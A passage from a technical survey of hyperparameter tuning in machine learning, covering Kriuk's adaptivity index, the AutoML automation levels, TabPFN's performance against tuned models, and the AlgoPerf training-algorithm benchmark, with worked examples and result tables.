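The experiment supports Kriuk's principle, since the methods became competitive only after their testers did the tuning that users would otherwise have done. It also shows why "conservation" is a misleading name. In physics, a conserved quantity keeps the same total, but the total effort of tuning can fall. If a thousand people use defaults that took one search to find, they avoid up to a thousand searches. Kriuk accepts that a good mechanism often replaces many settings with a few. The experiment doesn't establish whether the improved defaults would work on other tasks, because the researchers chose and tested them on the same eight.

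### Charging for the designers' settings

Kriuk proposes a rule that includes the designers' decisions. Among systems that perform well enough, the best is the one with the lowest total of

user's settings + λ × designers' settings

The designers' settings are those of the procedure that produced the system, such as the range of values in a search. The number λ states how much each of them counts relative to a setting left to the user. Both counts can be weighted, but every setting has a weight of 1 in this example. System A leaves 3 settings to its user and took 20 to design, while system B leaves 10 and took 2:

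| λ | System A (3 + 20λ) | System B (10 + 2λ) | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | A |
| 0.2 | 7 | 10.4 | A |
| 0.39 | 10.8 | 10.8 | About equal |
| 1 | 23 | 12 | B |

The totals are equal when 18λ = 7, so the order changes at λ ≈ 0.39. A developer who leaves out the design settings in effect sets λ to 0, and Kriuk reasonably asks people to state the value they use.

Kriuk's advice on choosing λ is less convincing. Kriuk recommends a value near 0 for a system deployed once, and a value near or above 1 for a system deployed many times, because every later user inherits the designers' choices. If the aim is to reduce human work, this is backwards. People choose the user's settings at every deployment but the design settings only once, so n deployments require 3n + 20 decisions for system A and 10n + 2 for system B. System B requires fewer decisions for one or two deployments, and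 system A for three or more. Dividing by n shows that λ should be 1/n, which falls as deployments increase. Kriuk's advice makes more sense if the concern is that inherited choices might not suit new users, but that is a risk of poor performance, which a count of settings measures poorly.

People also designed the procedure that the designers used, and the procedures behind that one. Kriuk excludes choices that the research community settled over decades, treating them as shared background. Some cutoff is necessary, but it gives developers another way to reduce a total, because they can classify a setting as background.

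### A profile instead of a single score

Kriuk also proposes a fuller evaluation, which rates a system on four axes and reports the ratings alongside its performance. The result is a profile with five parts. The axes require quite different tests:

| Axis | What the tester does | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter minimality | Lists every setting, including defaults, and lets the system choose as many as it can | The smallest set that people must still fix to keep performance close to its best |
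| Transferability | Moves the system to new kinds of task, some similar to the old ones and some very different | Performance for each amount of new data and each number of human decisions |
| Regime awareness | Feeds the system a stream of data whose character sometimes changes, without announcing the changes | The share of changes detected, the delay before the system responds, and false alarms |
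| Self-reconfiguration | Changes the task or conditions and leaves the system to adjust | Which parts it can change, the cost of each change, and any loss on earlier tasks |

For regime awareness, suppose a stream of hospital scans contains 20 changes, some sudden (a new scanner) and some gradual (an ageing one). If a system raises 22 alarms and 16 match real changes, it has detected 80% of the changes, and 27% of its alarms are false. The tester has to report both figures because a system that raised an alarm after every scan would detect all 20 changes.

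Parameter minimality resembles what Adkins and colleagues call a method's "effective hyperparameter dimensionality", the smallest number of settings that people must tune for each task to keep 95% of the performance they would get by tuning them all. In their experiments with four settings, some variants of PPO gained almost nothing after the third, while others kept improving with each one. Settings outside the tuned group stay at one value for all tasks and aren't counted, whereas Kriuk's axis counts them because a person chose that value. The narrower measure is easier to apply, since the tester doesn't need a complete list of human decisions. But it shares a weakness with the sensitivity measure. Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could make a method look less dependent on tuning by adding easy tasks on which any configuration does well.

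Kriuk ranks a system that needs many new examples and no human decisions higher on transferability than one that needs few examples and many decisions. That is reasonable when the examples take no human work to obtain. When people have to label them, as in the face-naming project, a system that needs 2,000 more labelled photographs may take far more of their time than one that needs them to choose five settings.

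The profile avoids the main fault of the product formula, which is that a high score on one factor can hide a low score on the other. But it seldom produces a ranking, because one system counts as more adaptive than another only if it is ahead on all five parts, and Kriuk expects that in most pairs neither will be. If one program needs fewer settings and another detects changes sooner, the reader has to decide which is more adaptive. The profile also takes a lot of work to complete. Transferability alone requires a table of results, and Kriuk notes that the field has no standard benchmark for adaptivity.

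### How many settings the data call for

Parameter minimality and both formulas treat zero as the ideal number of settings to leave to people, which conflicts with Kriuk's appeal to the minimum description length principle. To apply the principle to hyperparameters, Kriuk divides the combined description of the model and the data into three parts:

total length = L(H) + L(θ | H) + L(D | θ, H)

These are the bits needed to write down the hyperparameters H, the learned parameters θ, and whatever the model fails to predict about the data D. An extra setting is worth including if it saves more bits than it adds.

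Suppose a setting takes 10 bits to write down and improves predictions enough to save 0.005 bits per observation. It isn't worth including with 1,000 observations, when it saves 5 bits, but it is with 10,000, when it saves 50. Kriuk concludes that the best number of hyperparameters never falls as the data become more complex. A system should then offer its users as many settings as the data require, but no more than the data can determine.

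This advice is compatible with a target of zero only if the advice concerns all of a system's settings and the target concerns only those left to people. If the data require 30 settings, for example, the system could choose all 30 itself. But then the description-length argument gives no guidance about how many of them to leave to users, so Kriuk's application of it to users' settings doesn't follow.

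The argument also assumes that a more complex model needs more hyperparameters. But widening the middle layer of the face-naming network adds learned parameters without adding hyperparameters, because only the value of the width changes. Complex data can therefore justify a much larger model with the same list of hyperparameters.

Experiments with language models give some further reason for doubt. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters under many random configurations. They estimated the "effective" number of hyperparameters, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which changing the settings matters near the best configuration. This number fell towards one as the models grew, and the amount of training data affected it much less.

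Good configurations also became easier to find. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable error, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. At those rates, a 95% chance of finding at least one requires 37 random tries for the small model and 10 for the larger one.

These results suggest that people won't necessarily face more tuning as models and datasets grow. They also make the index harder to calculate, since the same list of settings would need different weights at different model sizes. But the models are tiny by current standards, and the results don't refute the description-length argument, because they measure how hard a model is to tune, not how many settings would give the shortest description.

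### Rough scores for the four systems

Much of the index is currently guesswork, as estimates for AlphaZero, TabPFN, the driverless taxi and the coding agent show. All four use a baseline of 50 settings, which is Kriuk's estimate of the minimum for a typical applied project, not a count for any of these systems. A "task" is one board game for AlphaZero, one table for TabPFN, one city for the taxi and one software job for the agent.

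| System | h | ρ | Product formula | Average formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 0 to 5 (guess) | 1 (assumed) | 0.90 to 1 | Near 0 |
| TabPFN | 0 | 1 on standard tables | 1 | Near 0 |
| Driverless taxi | 20 (guess) | 1 (assumed) | 0.60 | Near 0 |
| Coding agent | 0 to 10 (guess) | 0.9 (guess) | 0.72 to 0.90 | Low for the agent, higher for models it trains |

TabPFN has the best-supported inputs, because users set nothing for each table and its developer has compared it with tuned systems. ρ would be somewhat below 1 on tables whose later rows differ from the earlier ones.

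The taxi's score depends almost entirely on the guess that engineers adjust 20 settings for each new city. If they adjust 5, it scores 0.90, which matches AlphaZero's lower estimate. The same taxi scores 0.80 if the right baseline has 100 settings instead of 50. For the coding agent, the range for h reflects the dispute over prompts. The value is 0 if a prompt only states the task, and perhaps 10 if the user's instructions, choice of tools and permissions all count as settings.

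The average formula gives nearly every system a score at the bottom of the scale because developers fixed the designs and training settings of all four. The exception is the agent, whose score would depend on whether its list includes the settings of a model it trains for a user.

Even with accurate inputs, the table wouldn't show that AlphaZero is more adaptive than the coding agent. Kriuk defines the product formula relative to a task distribution, and the four systems have different task distributions. Moving from chess to Go is a much smaller change than moving from one arbitrary software job to another, so scores of 0.9 on board games and on software jobs represent very different achievements.

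## Automated machine learning and its levels of automation

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software usually chooses the type of model for a task and the model's hyperparameters. Kriuk's index counts the settings that people must choose for a system. *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) instead classifies AutoML tools by which steps of a data-science project they perform.

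### How a search works

An AutoML search needs a search space (the settings it can change and the range of each), a search method, a budget, and a validation score, which measures how well each candidate does on data held back from training. People normally decide all of these.

Suppose a lender has records of 6,000 past loans and wants to predict which new borrowers will default. It uses LightGBM, a program that builds a series of decision trees. Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko (2026), in *Beyond Foundation Models*, list a search space for LightGBM with ranges for 12 settings, and three of them are enough for an example: the learning rate (0.005 to 0.1), the number of end points, or leaves, in each tree (2 to 200), and the smallest number of rows that a leaf can contain (1 to 64). The search trains each candidate on 4,000 loans and measures its error on another 1,000. The last 1,000 loans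 are for a final test. The first try uses LightGBM's defaults, and the errors are invented:

| Try | Learning rate | Leaves | Minimum rows per leaf | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 31 | 20 | 13.1% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 150 | 2 | 14.6% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 12 | 40 | 12.8% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 60 | 10 | 12.0% |

The simplest method is grid search, which tries every combination of a few values per setting. With five values per setting, the number of combinations grows from 125 for three settings to 244 million for 12. Random search avoids this problem. It draws combinations independently until the budget runs out and returns the best one it tried, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains.

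Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next try. It fits a statistical model that predicts the error of any untried configuration and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A common rule then picks the configuration with the largest expected improvement:

EI = (b − μ) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (b − μ) / σ

Here b is the lowest error so far, μ is the predicted error, σ is its uncertainty, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density functions of the standard normal distribution. Suppose a configuration close to try 4 has a predicted error of 11.8% with an uncertainty of 0.2 percentage points, and one in an unexplored part of the space has a predicted error of 12.5% with an uncertainty of 1.5 points. Their expected improvements are 0.22 and 0.38 points, so the search tries the second configuration despite its higher predicted error. The search repeats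 this until it has used its full budget of, say, 25 tries, and then returns the configuration with the lowest validation error.

Bayesian optimisation can find better settings than specialists do. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) cites a 2012 experiment in which it improved on an expert's settings for an image-recognition network that was then among the best available. The developers of the Go program AlphaGo also used it. According to *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018), one round of tuning raised the program's win rate in games against itself from 50% to 66.5%.

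A longer search doesn't always give a better model. An error of 12% measured on 1,000 loans has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a configuration that leads by half a point may be ahead only by chance. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that in about 10% of cases, the search chose a configuration that did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried. Chistyakov and colleagues found that random searches over 4,000 configurations did no better on average than searches over 200.

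The search ranges also matter. When the same researchers selected the 200 most useful LightGBM configurations from a pool of 4,000, 21% of the selected learning rates came from the lowest tenth of the sampling distribution. This suggests that the people who set the range should have extended it downwards, because the search couldn't extend it itself.

Neural architecture search applies the same procedure to the design of a neural network. For the face-naming network, a person could allow one, two or three middle layers of 50, 100 or 200 units each, which gives 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 designs. With five learning rates for each design, there are 195 candidates to train. Larger searches have too many candidates to train them all, so in some versions a second neural network proposes designs and is trained on their validation scores to propose better ones. A person no longer picks the width of each layer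 but still decides which kinds of layer the search can use.

### Seven levels of automation

Karmaker and colleagues define seven levels, and the software does more at each one:

| Level | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: people program the learning algorithm themselves | Python, C++ |
| 1 | Trains one type of model | A ready-made decision tree |
| 2 | Also helps to tune and compare models, as separate steps | Weka, scikit-learn |
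| 3 | Trains, tunes and compares models in a joint search | Auto-WEKA |
| 4 | Also constructs features | MLBazaar |
| 5 | Also builds the labelled training and test sets | ComposeML with a level 4 tool |
| 6 | Also formulates the prediction problem, summarises the results and makes recommendations | None in 2020 |

The loan search is at level 3. Someone at the lender still has to decide what to predict, assemble and label the records, and turn them into useful columns, or features. A level 4 tool also constructs the features. In one of the paper's examples, a wind-energy company wants to predict turbine failures from sensor readings that mean little to a data scientist. The tool proposes features, and the company's engineers check them.

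Level 5 adds what the paper calls prediction engineering. For example, if a railway wants to forecast engine failures caused by bad weather, someone has to define "bad weather" in terms of measurements and then find the right examples in years of records. At level 6, doctors who have brain recordings and are interested in epilepsy could state their goal, and the software would turn it into a prediction problem.

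Karmaker and colleagues consider formulating the problem one of the most critical steps, and in 2020 people still did it by hand. A formulation specifies an outcome to predict, the period over which to calculate it, and how far ahead to predict it. The paper's case study uses records of US flights from 2015. An airline that wants to "understand delays" could predict the longest delay of any of its flights or the average delay at each airport, for tomorrow or for next week. The records contain seven measures of delay, and the software can summarise each by its sum, average, minimum or maximum for five kinds of entity (airline, flight number, aircraft, origin and destination). That makes 140 possible problems before anyone chooses a period or adds a filter, such as cancelled flights only.

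The search procedure from the loan example cannot choose among these 140 problems, because validation scores can only be used to compare models that solve the same problem. Minimum delays may be easier to predict than maximum delays, but predicting them may be of no use to the airline. To automate the choice, software would need a measure of how useful each problem is to solve, and the paper leaves open how to construct one.

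The order of the levels assumes that tools automate the steps in a fixed sequence, so a program that only proposed prediction problems would not fit any level. The definitions omit data cleaning, although the paper lists it among a data scientist's tasks. According to the paper, a yes or no for each step is enough to classify a tool, but levels 2 and 3 cover the same steps and differ only in whether the tool combines them.

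A tool's level is also a poor guide to how many settings its user must choose. A level 3 tool may require its user to specify a dozen ranges, whereas a level 1 tool with good defaults may require nothing. The levels don't show whether a tool learns from earlier tasks, either. *Automated Machine Learning* (2020) proposes a separate three-level scale whose top level is for systems that use their record on earlier tasks to recommend methods for a new one. Learning from earlier tasks matters for TabPFN, whose ability comes from millions of them.

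### How TabPFN predicts without a search

TabPFN (Tabular Prior-data Fitted Network) comes closest to a predictor that needs no tuning for individual tasks. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained its second version only on artificial tables (*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Nature, 2025).

To make a table, the software draws a random diagram of causes and effects and feeds random numbers into its starting points. It transforms the numbers along each arrow, for example with a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds noise. Some points become the table's columns, and another becomes the target, the column to predict. The software also deletes values from some tables so that the network learns to handle missing data.

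During pretraining, the network receives a table in which some rows lack their target values, and it predicts these from the complete rows. The error for each prediction is:

−log q(y | x, D)

D stands for the complete rows, x for the incomplete row and q for the probability that the network assigns to the correct value y. The error is 0.22 when q is 0.8 and 2.30 when q is 0.1. The researchers repeated this for about 130 million tables, which took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

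After that the weights stay fixed, and the lender would get a probability of default for each new application in a single pass. The network updates each cell of the table using the other cells in its row and then the cells in its column. It processes each new application using the labelled loans but not the other new applications.

Hollmann and colleagues recommend this version for tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and it can distinguish at most ten classes. The tables in pretraining had up to 2,048 labelled rows and 160 columns, so the network works on larger tables than it trained on.

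### The comparison with tuned models

The Nature study tested TabPFN on 29 classification datasets, where the target is a category, and 28 regression datasets, where it is a number. For each dataset, the researchers trained on 90% of the rows, tested on the rest and repeated this ten times with different splits. Competing methods had up to four hours of random search per dataset. CatBoost, another program that builds decision trees, was the strongest competitor with default settings:

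| Method | Default settings | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, classification | 0.939 | 0.952 |
| CatBoost, classification | 0.752 | 0.822 |
| TabPFN, regression | 0.923 | 0.968 |
| CatBoost, regression | 0.872 | 0.875 |

In classification, TabPFN with default settings took 2.8 seconds on average and beat every individual competitor tuned for four hours. It also beat the AutoML system AutoGluon, which scored 0.914 after four hours. In regression, however, TabPFN needed five minutes of tuning and ensembling to beat AutoGluon.

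The scale exaggerates some differences, because the best method on each dataset scores 1 and the worst scores 0. If all the methods fall between 90% and 92% on some measure, a difference of one percentage point becomes 0.5. TabPFN is also slow to make predictions after the initial pass. With 10,000 rows and 10 columns, it took 0.2 seconds to predict one new row, a thousand times as long as CatBoost.

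The table also shows that tuning improves TabPFN's results, although they are good without a search. The researchers advise data scientists to keep working on features, data cleaning and problem framing.

### The newest version and outside tests

TabPFN-3.5, which Prior Labs released in September 2026, handles up to 6,000 columns, three times as many as the previous version. It ranked first on TALENT, a collection of 300 datasets, and on TabArena, a regularly updated benchmark. *TabArena* (2025) selected the benchmark's 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates. TabPFN-3.5 no longer needs several of the data transformations that people had added to earlier versions. By default, it still runs eight times on rearranged copies of the table and combines the results.

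Its developer ran those tests, but there is some outside evidence. Chistyakov and colleagues, of Yandex and HSE University, compared 58 methods on BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets. TabPFN-3.5 ranked above their own best entry, which came seventh and used LightGBM with automatically generated features. The LightGBM entry ranked above TabPFN-3, the previous version of TabPFN, and predicted a single row in 4.4 milliseconds, while TabPFN-3 took at least 243.

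The LightGBM entry succeeded partly because it used artificial tables, as TabPFN does. The researchers generated 4,000 tables, tried 4,000 LightGBM configurations on all of them and kept 25 that worked well together. For a new dataset, a search only has to train those 25. Artificial tables can therefore improve an ordinary AutoML search as well as replace it.

Predicting without a search doesn't always use fewer computing resources. On the median BeyondArena dataset, TabPFN-3 used 53 seconds of GPU time, while a search over 26 LightGBM configurations used the equivalent of about 2.4 minutes. But on average, TabPFN-3 used 42 minutes and the search used the equivalent of 6. Very large tables explain much of the reversal, because the network's computing time grows with the square of the number of rows once a table is large enough.

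*Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena and tested models that predate TabPFN-3.5. Pretrained networks, including two versions of TabPFN, did well on tables of up to 100,000 rows but fell behind tuned models on larger ones. They also did worse when the test rows came from groups missing from the labelled data. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, so these unfavourable findings are more credible.

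Tests on medical data are less favourable to TabPFN. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve conventional models on twelve medical tasks, such as predicting whether a cancer patient would survive for five years. The best conventional model beat TabPFN on ten of them, usually by less than 0.02 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TabPFN also took 5.5 times as long at the median. However, the researchers picked the best conventional model for each task by its final score, so a user who had to choose a model in advance would do somewhat worse.

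*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost, a program similar to LightGBM, on eight medical datasets. Each scored higher on four. The two largest gaps were on sets of intensive-care records, where XGBoost scored 0.819 to TabPFN-3's 0.792 on one and 0.792 to 0.759 on the other.

These results support the claim that a pretrained network can match or beat tuned models on most small and medium-sized tables, but they don't justify giving up the search entirely. The outside medical tests used older versions of TabPFN, so they may understate what TabPFN-3.5 can do.

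### Does TabPFN configure itself?

The technical literature has support for both the view that people fixed TabPFN's configuration during pretraining and the view that the network works it out for each table.

*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) describes such networks as "pre-tuned, but untrained predictors". TabPFN's development fits this description. Hollmann and colleagues used random searches to choose the settings of their table generator and judged the results on a separate collection of development datasets. They also tried several learning rates for pretraining and ran another search for the default ways of preparing data. This tuning took place before anyone used the model, much as Kriuk's "conservation of tuning effort" suggests. People also chose TabPFN-3.5's default of eight runs per table, which scores 0 in Kriuk's average formula.

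The case for self-configuration starts from what pretraining teaches the network. *Position* (2025), a paper that advocates this kind of network, describes pretraining as a phase in which the network learns how to learn from new data. In theory, the network approximates an average over every explanation h that the table generator could produce:

p(y | x, D) = sum over h of p(y | x, D, h) × p(h | D)

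The weights p(h | D), which TabPFN never calculates explicitly, depend on the table. Suppose the loan example has only two explanations, equally likely at first. In one, the risk of default rises steadily with debt, and in the other, it jumps at a threshold. If the lender's records are four times as probable under the threshold explanation, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8. For a borrower whose risk is 30% under the steady explanation and 60% under the threshold one, the prediction is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 60% = 54%. Another lender's records could reverse the weights. An AutoML search does something similar when it selects a flexible model for one table and a simple one for another.

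The two views are compatible because people fixed the range of possible explanations and the network infers which of them suit the table. The views have different implications for tables outside that range. A search measures each candidate's error on the user's own data, so a poor result is visible, but TabPFN's single pass includes no such check. When earlier versions did badly on data from new groups, Prior Labs changed the table generator to produce more realistic examples of that kind and trained a new network. So TabPFN configures itself for tables like those in its pretraining, and people reconfigure it for other kinds.

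This provides more self-configuration than a default learning rate, which is the same for every table, but less than a system would need to detect that a new kind of table calls for a different method.

### The four systems on the AutoML levels

TabPFN fits best at level 3. It replaces training, tuning and model comparison with one operation, and it automatically fills in missing values and encodes categories. That covers some of the feature work of level 4, but people still have to frame the problem and label the rows. Placing it at level 3 depends on counting model comparison as automated, even though TabPFN doesn't compare separate models when given a new table.

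The levels don't apply to AlphaZero. It has no table of past examples to clean or label, because it generates its own data by playing against itself, and the rules of the game define its task. But AutoML did contribute to its development. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the developers of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, tuned the hyperparameters with Bayesian optimisation, and AlphaZero reused them.

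The levels don't apply to the driverless taxi either, because they classify tools for building models and the taxi is a finished product. The company's engineers may use a level 3 tool to train the network that recognises pedestrians, but the tool's level doesn't measure how independently the car drives.

The levels apply to the coding agent only when someone asks it to build a predictive model. It can then attempt every step up to level 6, since it can suggest a prediction problem, write the code that labels the data and explain the results in plain language. Language-model agents can also run experiments in place of a fixed AutoML search. But the levels depend only on whether software performs a step, so an agent that proposes a useless prediction problem reaches the same level as one that proposes a good one. They also don't distinguish an agent that chooses the problem alone from one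 that offers the airline five options and waits for the airline to decide.

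## AlgoPerf: a contest that counts tuning as a cost

AutoML software and pretrained networks such as TabPFN spare people much of the tuning. But anyone who trains a new neural network still has to choose a training algorithm, which uses the slopes of the error to correct the network's weights. Most training algorithms have settings of their own. AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, ranks training algorithms by how quickly they train a range of networks and limits how much each can be tuned. One version of the contest doesn't let people adjust the algorithm for individual tasks.

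### Rankings that depend on the tuning budget

Suppose 10% of algorithm A's configurations reach 95% accuracy and the rest reach 70%, while every configuration of algorithm B reaches 85%. After k random tries, the expected best result for A is

95 − 25 × 0.9ᵏ

One try gives 72.5%, eight give 84.2%, nine give 85.3% and twenty give 92%. B is the better choice for someone limited to eight tries, but A is better with nine. Comparing only each algorithm's best result would put A first.

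Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, found changes of this kind in experiments on nine tasks. For two common algorithms, Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), they compared tuning several settings at once with tuning only the learning rate and leaving everything else at standard values. On the classification tasks, tuning only the learning rate gave better average results with up to 16 tries. With more tries, tuning several settings did better on two of the image datasets.

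Averaged over all nine tasks, the SGD variants were about 20% behind Adam with only its learning rate tuned when budgets were small, and about 10% behind when they were large. Tuning all of Adam's settings came within 2–3% of tuning only its learning rate. At every budget, tuning only Adam's learning rate was still the most likely way to get the best result, so the optimizers changed rank on particular tasks but not overall.

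The range of values to search also matters. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tuned AdamW, a variant of Adam, with 20 tries from a narrow range and 20 from a wide one. The narrow range gave better results on all eight tasks, although the wide range contained it and could not have done worse with unlimited tries. One image classifier had an error rate of 23.3% with the narrow range and 24.3% with the wide one. Researchers can therefore make a new algorithm look good, perhaps without noticing, by searching too wide a range for the old one.

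Unequal tuning has probably inflated published results. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, retested algorithms claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. When they tuned every algorithm carefully, the speedups were smaller, and only about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

### Workloads, targets and scores

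Dahl and colleagues designed AlgoPerf to make such comparisons fair. Each task, or "workload", has a fixed dataset, network, measure of error, target result and time limit. The first competition used eight workloads:

| Task | Network | Target | Time limit for one run with external tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | DLRM | Error measure of 0.124 | 2.1 hours |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | U-Net | Similarity of 0.724 | 2.5 hours |
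| Classifying images | ResNet-50 | 22.6% errors | 17.5 hours |
| Classifying images | Vision transformer | 22.7% errors | 21.5 hours |
| Recognising speech | Conformer | 8.6% of words wrong | 17 hours |
| Recognising speech | DeepSpeech | 12% of words wrong | 15.4 hours |
| Predicting properties of molecules | Graph network | Precision of 0.281 | 5.1 hours |
| Translating text | Transformer | BLEU score of 30.8 | 13.4 hours |

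The organisers ran every entry on the same type of machine, with eight V100 graphics processors. Entrants choose how the weights are updated, the order of the training data and the number of examples per weight update. Only the number of examples can differ by workload, and entrants cannot alter the network.

The score depends on r, an entry's time on a workload divided by the fastest entry's time. A "performance profile" plots the share of workloads on which r is no greater than τ, for every τ from 1 to 4. The final score is the area under that curve, scaled so that an entry that is fastest on every workload gets 1. Averaging the following figure over the workloads gives the same result:

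workload score = (4 − r) / 3

An entry scores 0 on a workload if it misses the target or takes more than 4 times as long as the fastest entry. An entry that takes 1.12 times as long as the fastest scores 0.96. Missing a target therefore lowers the score far more than being a little slow, which favours algorithms that work on every task.

The contest has two rulesets, external tuning and self-tuning. Under external tuning, an entry includes either a range for each setting or a list of five configurations. The organisers try five configurations on each workload and count only the fastest. Under self-tuning, each workload gets a single run, and any time the algorithm spends trying out settings counts towards its result. The algorithm can adjust its settings during the run or use the same fixed settings on every workload. In the first competition, self-tuning entries had three times as long to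 reach the target.

External tuning limits the number of tries but doesn't charge for them, because the four slower tries have no effect on the score.

### The first competition

The first competition drew 18 entries from 10 teams, and MLCommons could score 15 of them. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) analyses the results. Under external tuning, five of the ten scored entries beat the baseline, a version of NadamW that the organisers had tuned for that ruleset. Meta's Distributed Shampoo won, scoring 0.78 against the baseline's 0.57 and taking 28% less time on average. Adam and its variants scale the correction for each weight separately, whereas Shampoo also accounts for how the weights in a layer affect one another.

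Only one of the five entries in the self-tuning ruleset beat the baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW, by researchers from Meta and Samsung, scored 0.85 to the baseline's 0.82 and took 8% less time. Scores from different rulesets aren't comparable, because each score depends on the fastest entries in its own ruleset.

The speed-ups are less informative than the scores, because they are calculated as if an entry that missed a target had reached it just after the time limit. CASPR Adaptive, for example, came third for average speed under external tuning even though it had valid times on only four of the eight workloads.

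No entry reached every target, and only one reliably trained ResNet-50 to the required accuracy. The organisers also tested entries on six altered workloads they created after the entries were final. Counting these workloads and the baseline algorithms, algorithms ran out of time in 33 of 154 cases under external tuning (21%) and 31 of 84 under self-tuning (37%). A few others crashed.

The self-tuning entries that automated the most performed poorly. One tried three configurations of NadamW in turn and took 92% longer than the baseline. Two others took about 2.6 times as long as the baseline. They used a learned optimiser, a neural network that its developer had trained on small tasks to produce the corrections. The winner and the baseline each used one fixed configuration for every task. The ruleset therefore rewarded good defaults more than self-configuration. The formulas for Kriuk's adaptivity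 index also treat these two properties differently.

### Training without a preset schedule

Most training recipes raise the learning rate briefly at the start and then lower it to zero by a planned final step, T. A common rule for lowering it is

rate at step t = η × (1 + cos(πt/T)) / 2

The learning rate is η at the start, half of η at the midpoint and zero at step T, which a person has to choose in advance. If the run stops early, the rate is still high and the weights haven't settled. If it continues past T, the rate is zero and the model learns nothing more.

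Schedule-Free AdamW avoids this by keeping three versions of the weights, which *Through the River* (2025) calls x, y and z:

- y = (1 − β) × z + β × x
- new z = z − γ × (correction calculated at y)
- new x = the average of all values of z so far

The algorithm measures the slope of the error at y, uses it to move z, and returns x, the average of the z values, as the trained network. If the best value of a weight is 0.5 and z takes the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, then x goes from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. Each new value of z has less influence on x because the average includes more values. Averaging therefore settles the weights much as a falling learning rate would, but without a planned final step.

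Schedule-Free AdamW removes one difficult decision, but its developers still have to choose several other settings. AlgoPerf's organisers list a search range for it that covers five: the learning rate γ, the mixing value β, a value that controls how quickly the scaling of corrections responds to new slopes, the strength of weight decay (which shrinks the weights slightly at each step) and the share of the run spent raising the learning rate at the start. The winning team chose one configuration for all eight workloads. *Through the River* notes that the method is sensitive to its momentum settings, which include β, and does worse when each correction uses many examples.

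### The 2026 results

In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) tested 13 self-tuning entries on a revised benchmark. The revision added a small language model as a ninth workload, moved to newer hardware and cut the self-tuning time limit from three times the external-tuning limit to one and a half times.

An updated version of Schedule-Free AdamW won again, with a score of 0.57, and reached six of the nine targets. Its developers had corrected a fault that affected ResNet-50. The original version collected statistics about the network's signals at y but used them to evaluate x, so the updated version makes an extra pass at x every third step. It trained ResNet-50 more steadily but still missed that target, as did every other entry. The 13 entries together missed 61 of 117 targets.

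The runner-up, a version of AdEMAMix, did well because one of its settings effectively disabled its main feature. AdEMAMix adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW. This entry phased in the average over 500,000 steps, but the workloads last only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the average had almost no effect and the entry was essentially a well-tuned AdamW. Another version, which phased in the average soon enough for it to take effect, came twelfth. That version rose to second place when the researchers made the targets 10% easier, so its low rank partly reflects targets it narrowly missed.

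The choice of fixed settings also mattered a lot for Muon, an algorithm that adjusts whole matrices of weights at once. Sharing its calculations among the graphics processors raised its score from 0.30 to 0.31, and better settings then raised it to 0.42. Both improvements took human work before the contest that is not reflected in the score.

### What an algorithm loses without tuning

The 2026 study also measured how much each algorithm depends on tuning for individual workloads. It ran 100 configurations of four algorithms on all nine workloads. It scored each run by dividing the time limit by the time needed to reach the target, so a run that took half the limit scored 2. It used an estimate for runs that fell short of the target.

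| Algorithm | Tuned for each workload | Best single configuration | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47% |
| NadamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 66% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 42% |
| DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 | 61% |

Muon is clearly the best of the four with separate tuning, while NadamW is slightly ahead with one configuration for everything. DiLoCo, which periodically combines many small steps into a larger one, had the best expected score with five tries or fewer.

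DiLoCo's advantage may come partly from its narrower search range. Only 1% of its configurations did very badly, compared with 70% for NadamW. But the highest learning rate in DiLoCo's range was about three times the lowest, while NadamW's range spanned a factor of 500. People had already ruled out most of the bad values for DiLoCo, which is the same problem that Dahl and colleagues found with AdamW.

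Adkins and colleagues measure sensitivity in reinforcement learning using the same two averages, but they subtract one from the other instead of dividing, which can change the ranking. In the table, NadamW keeps the largest share of its score, but DiLoCo loses the fewest points (0.49, compared with 0.52 for NadamW). To stop tasks with large rewards from dominating, Adkins and colleagues first rescale each task's scores so that the 5th percentile becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1.

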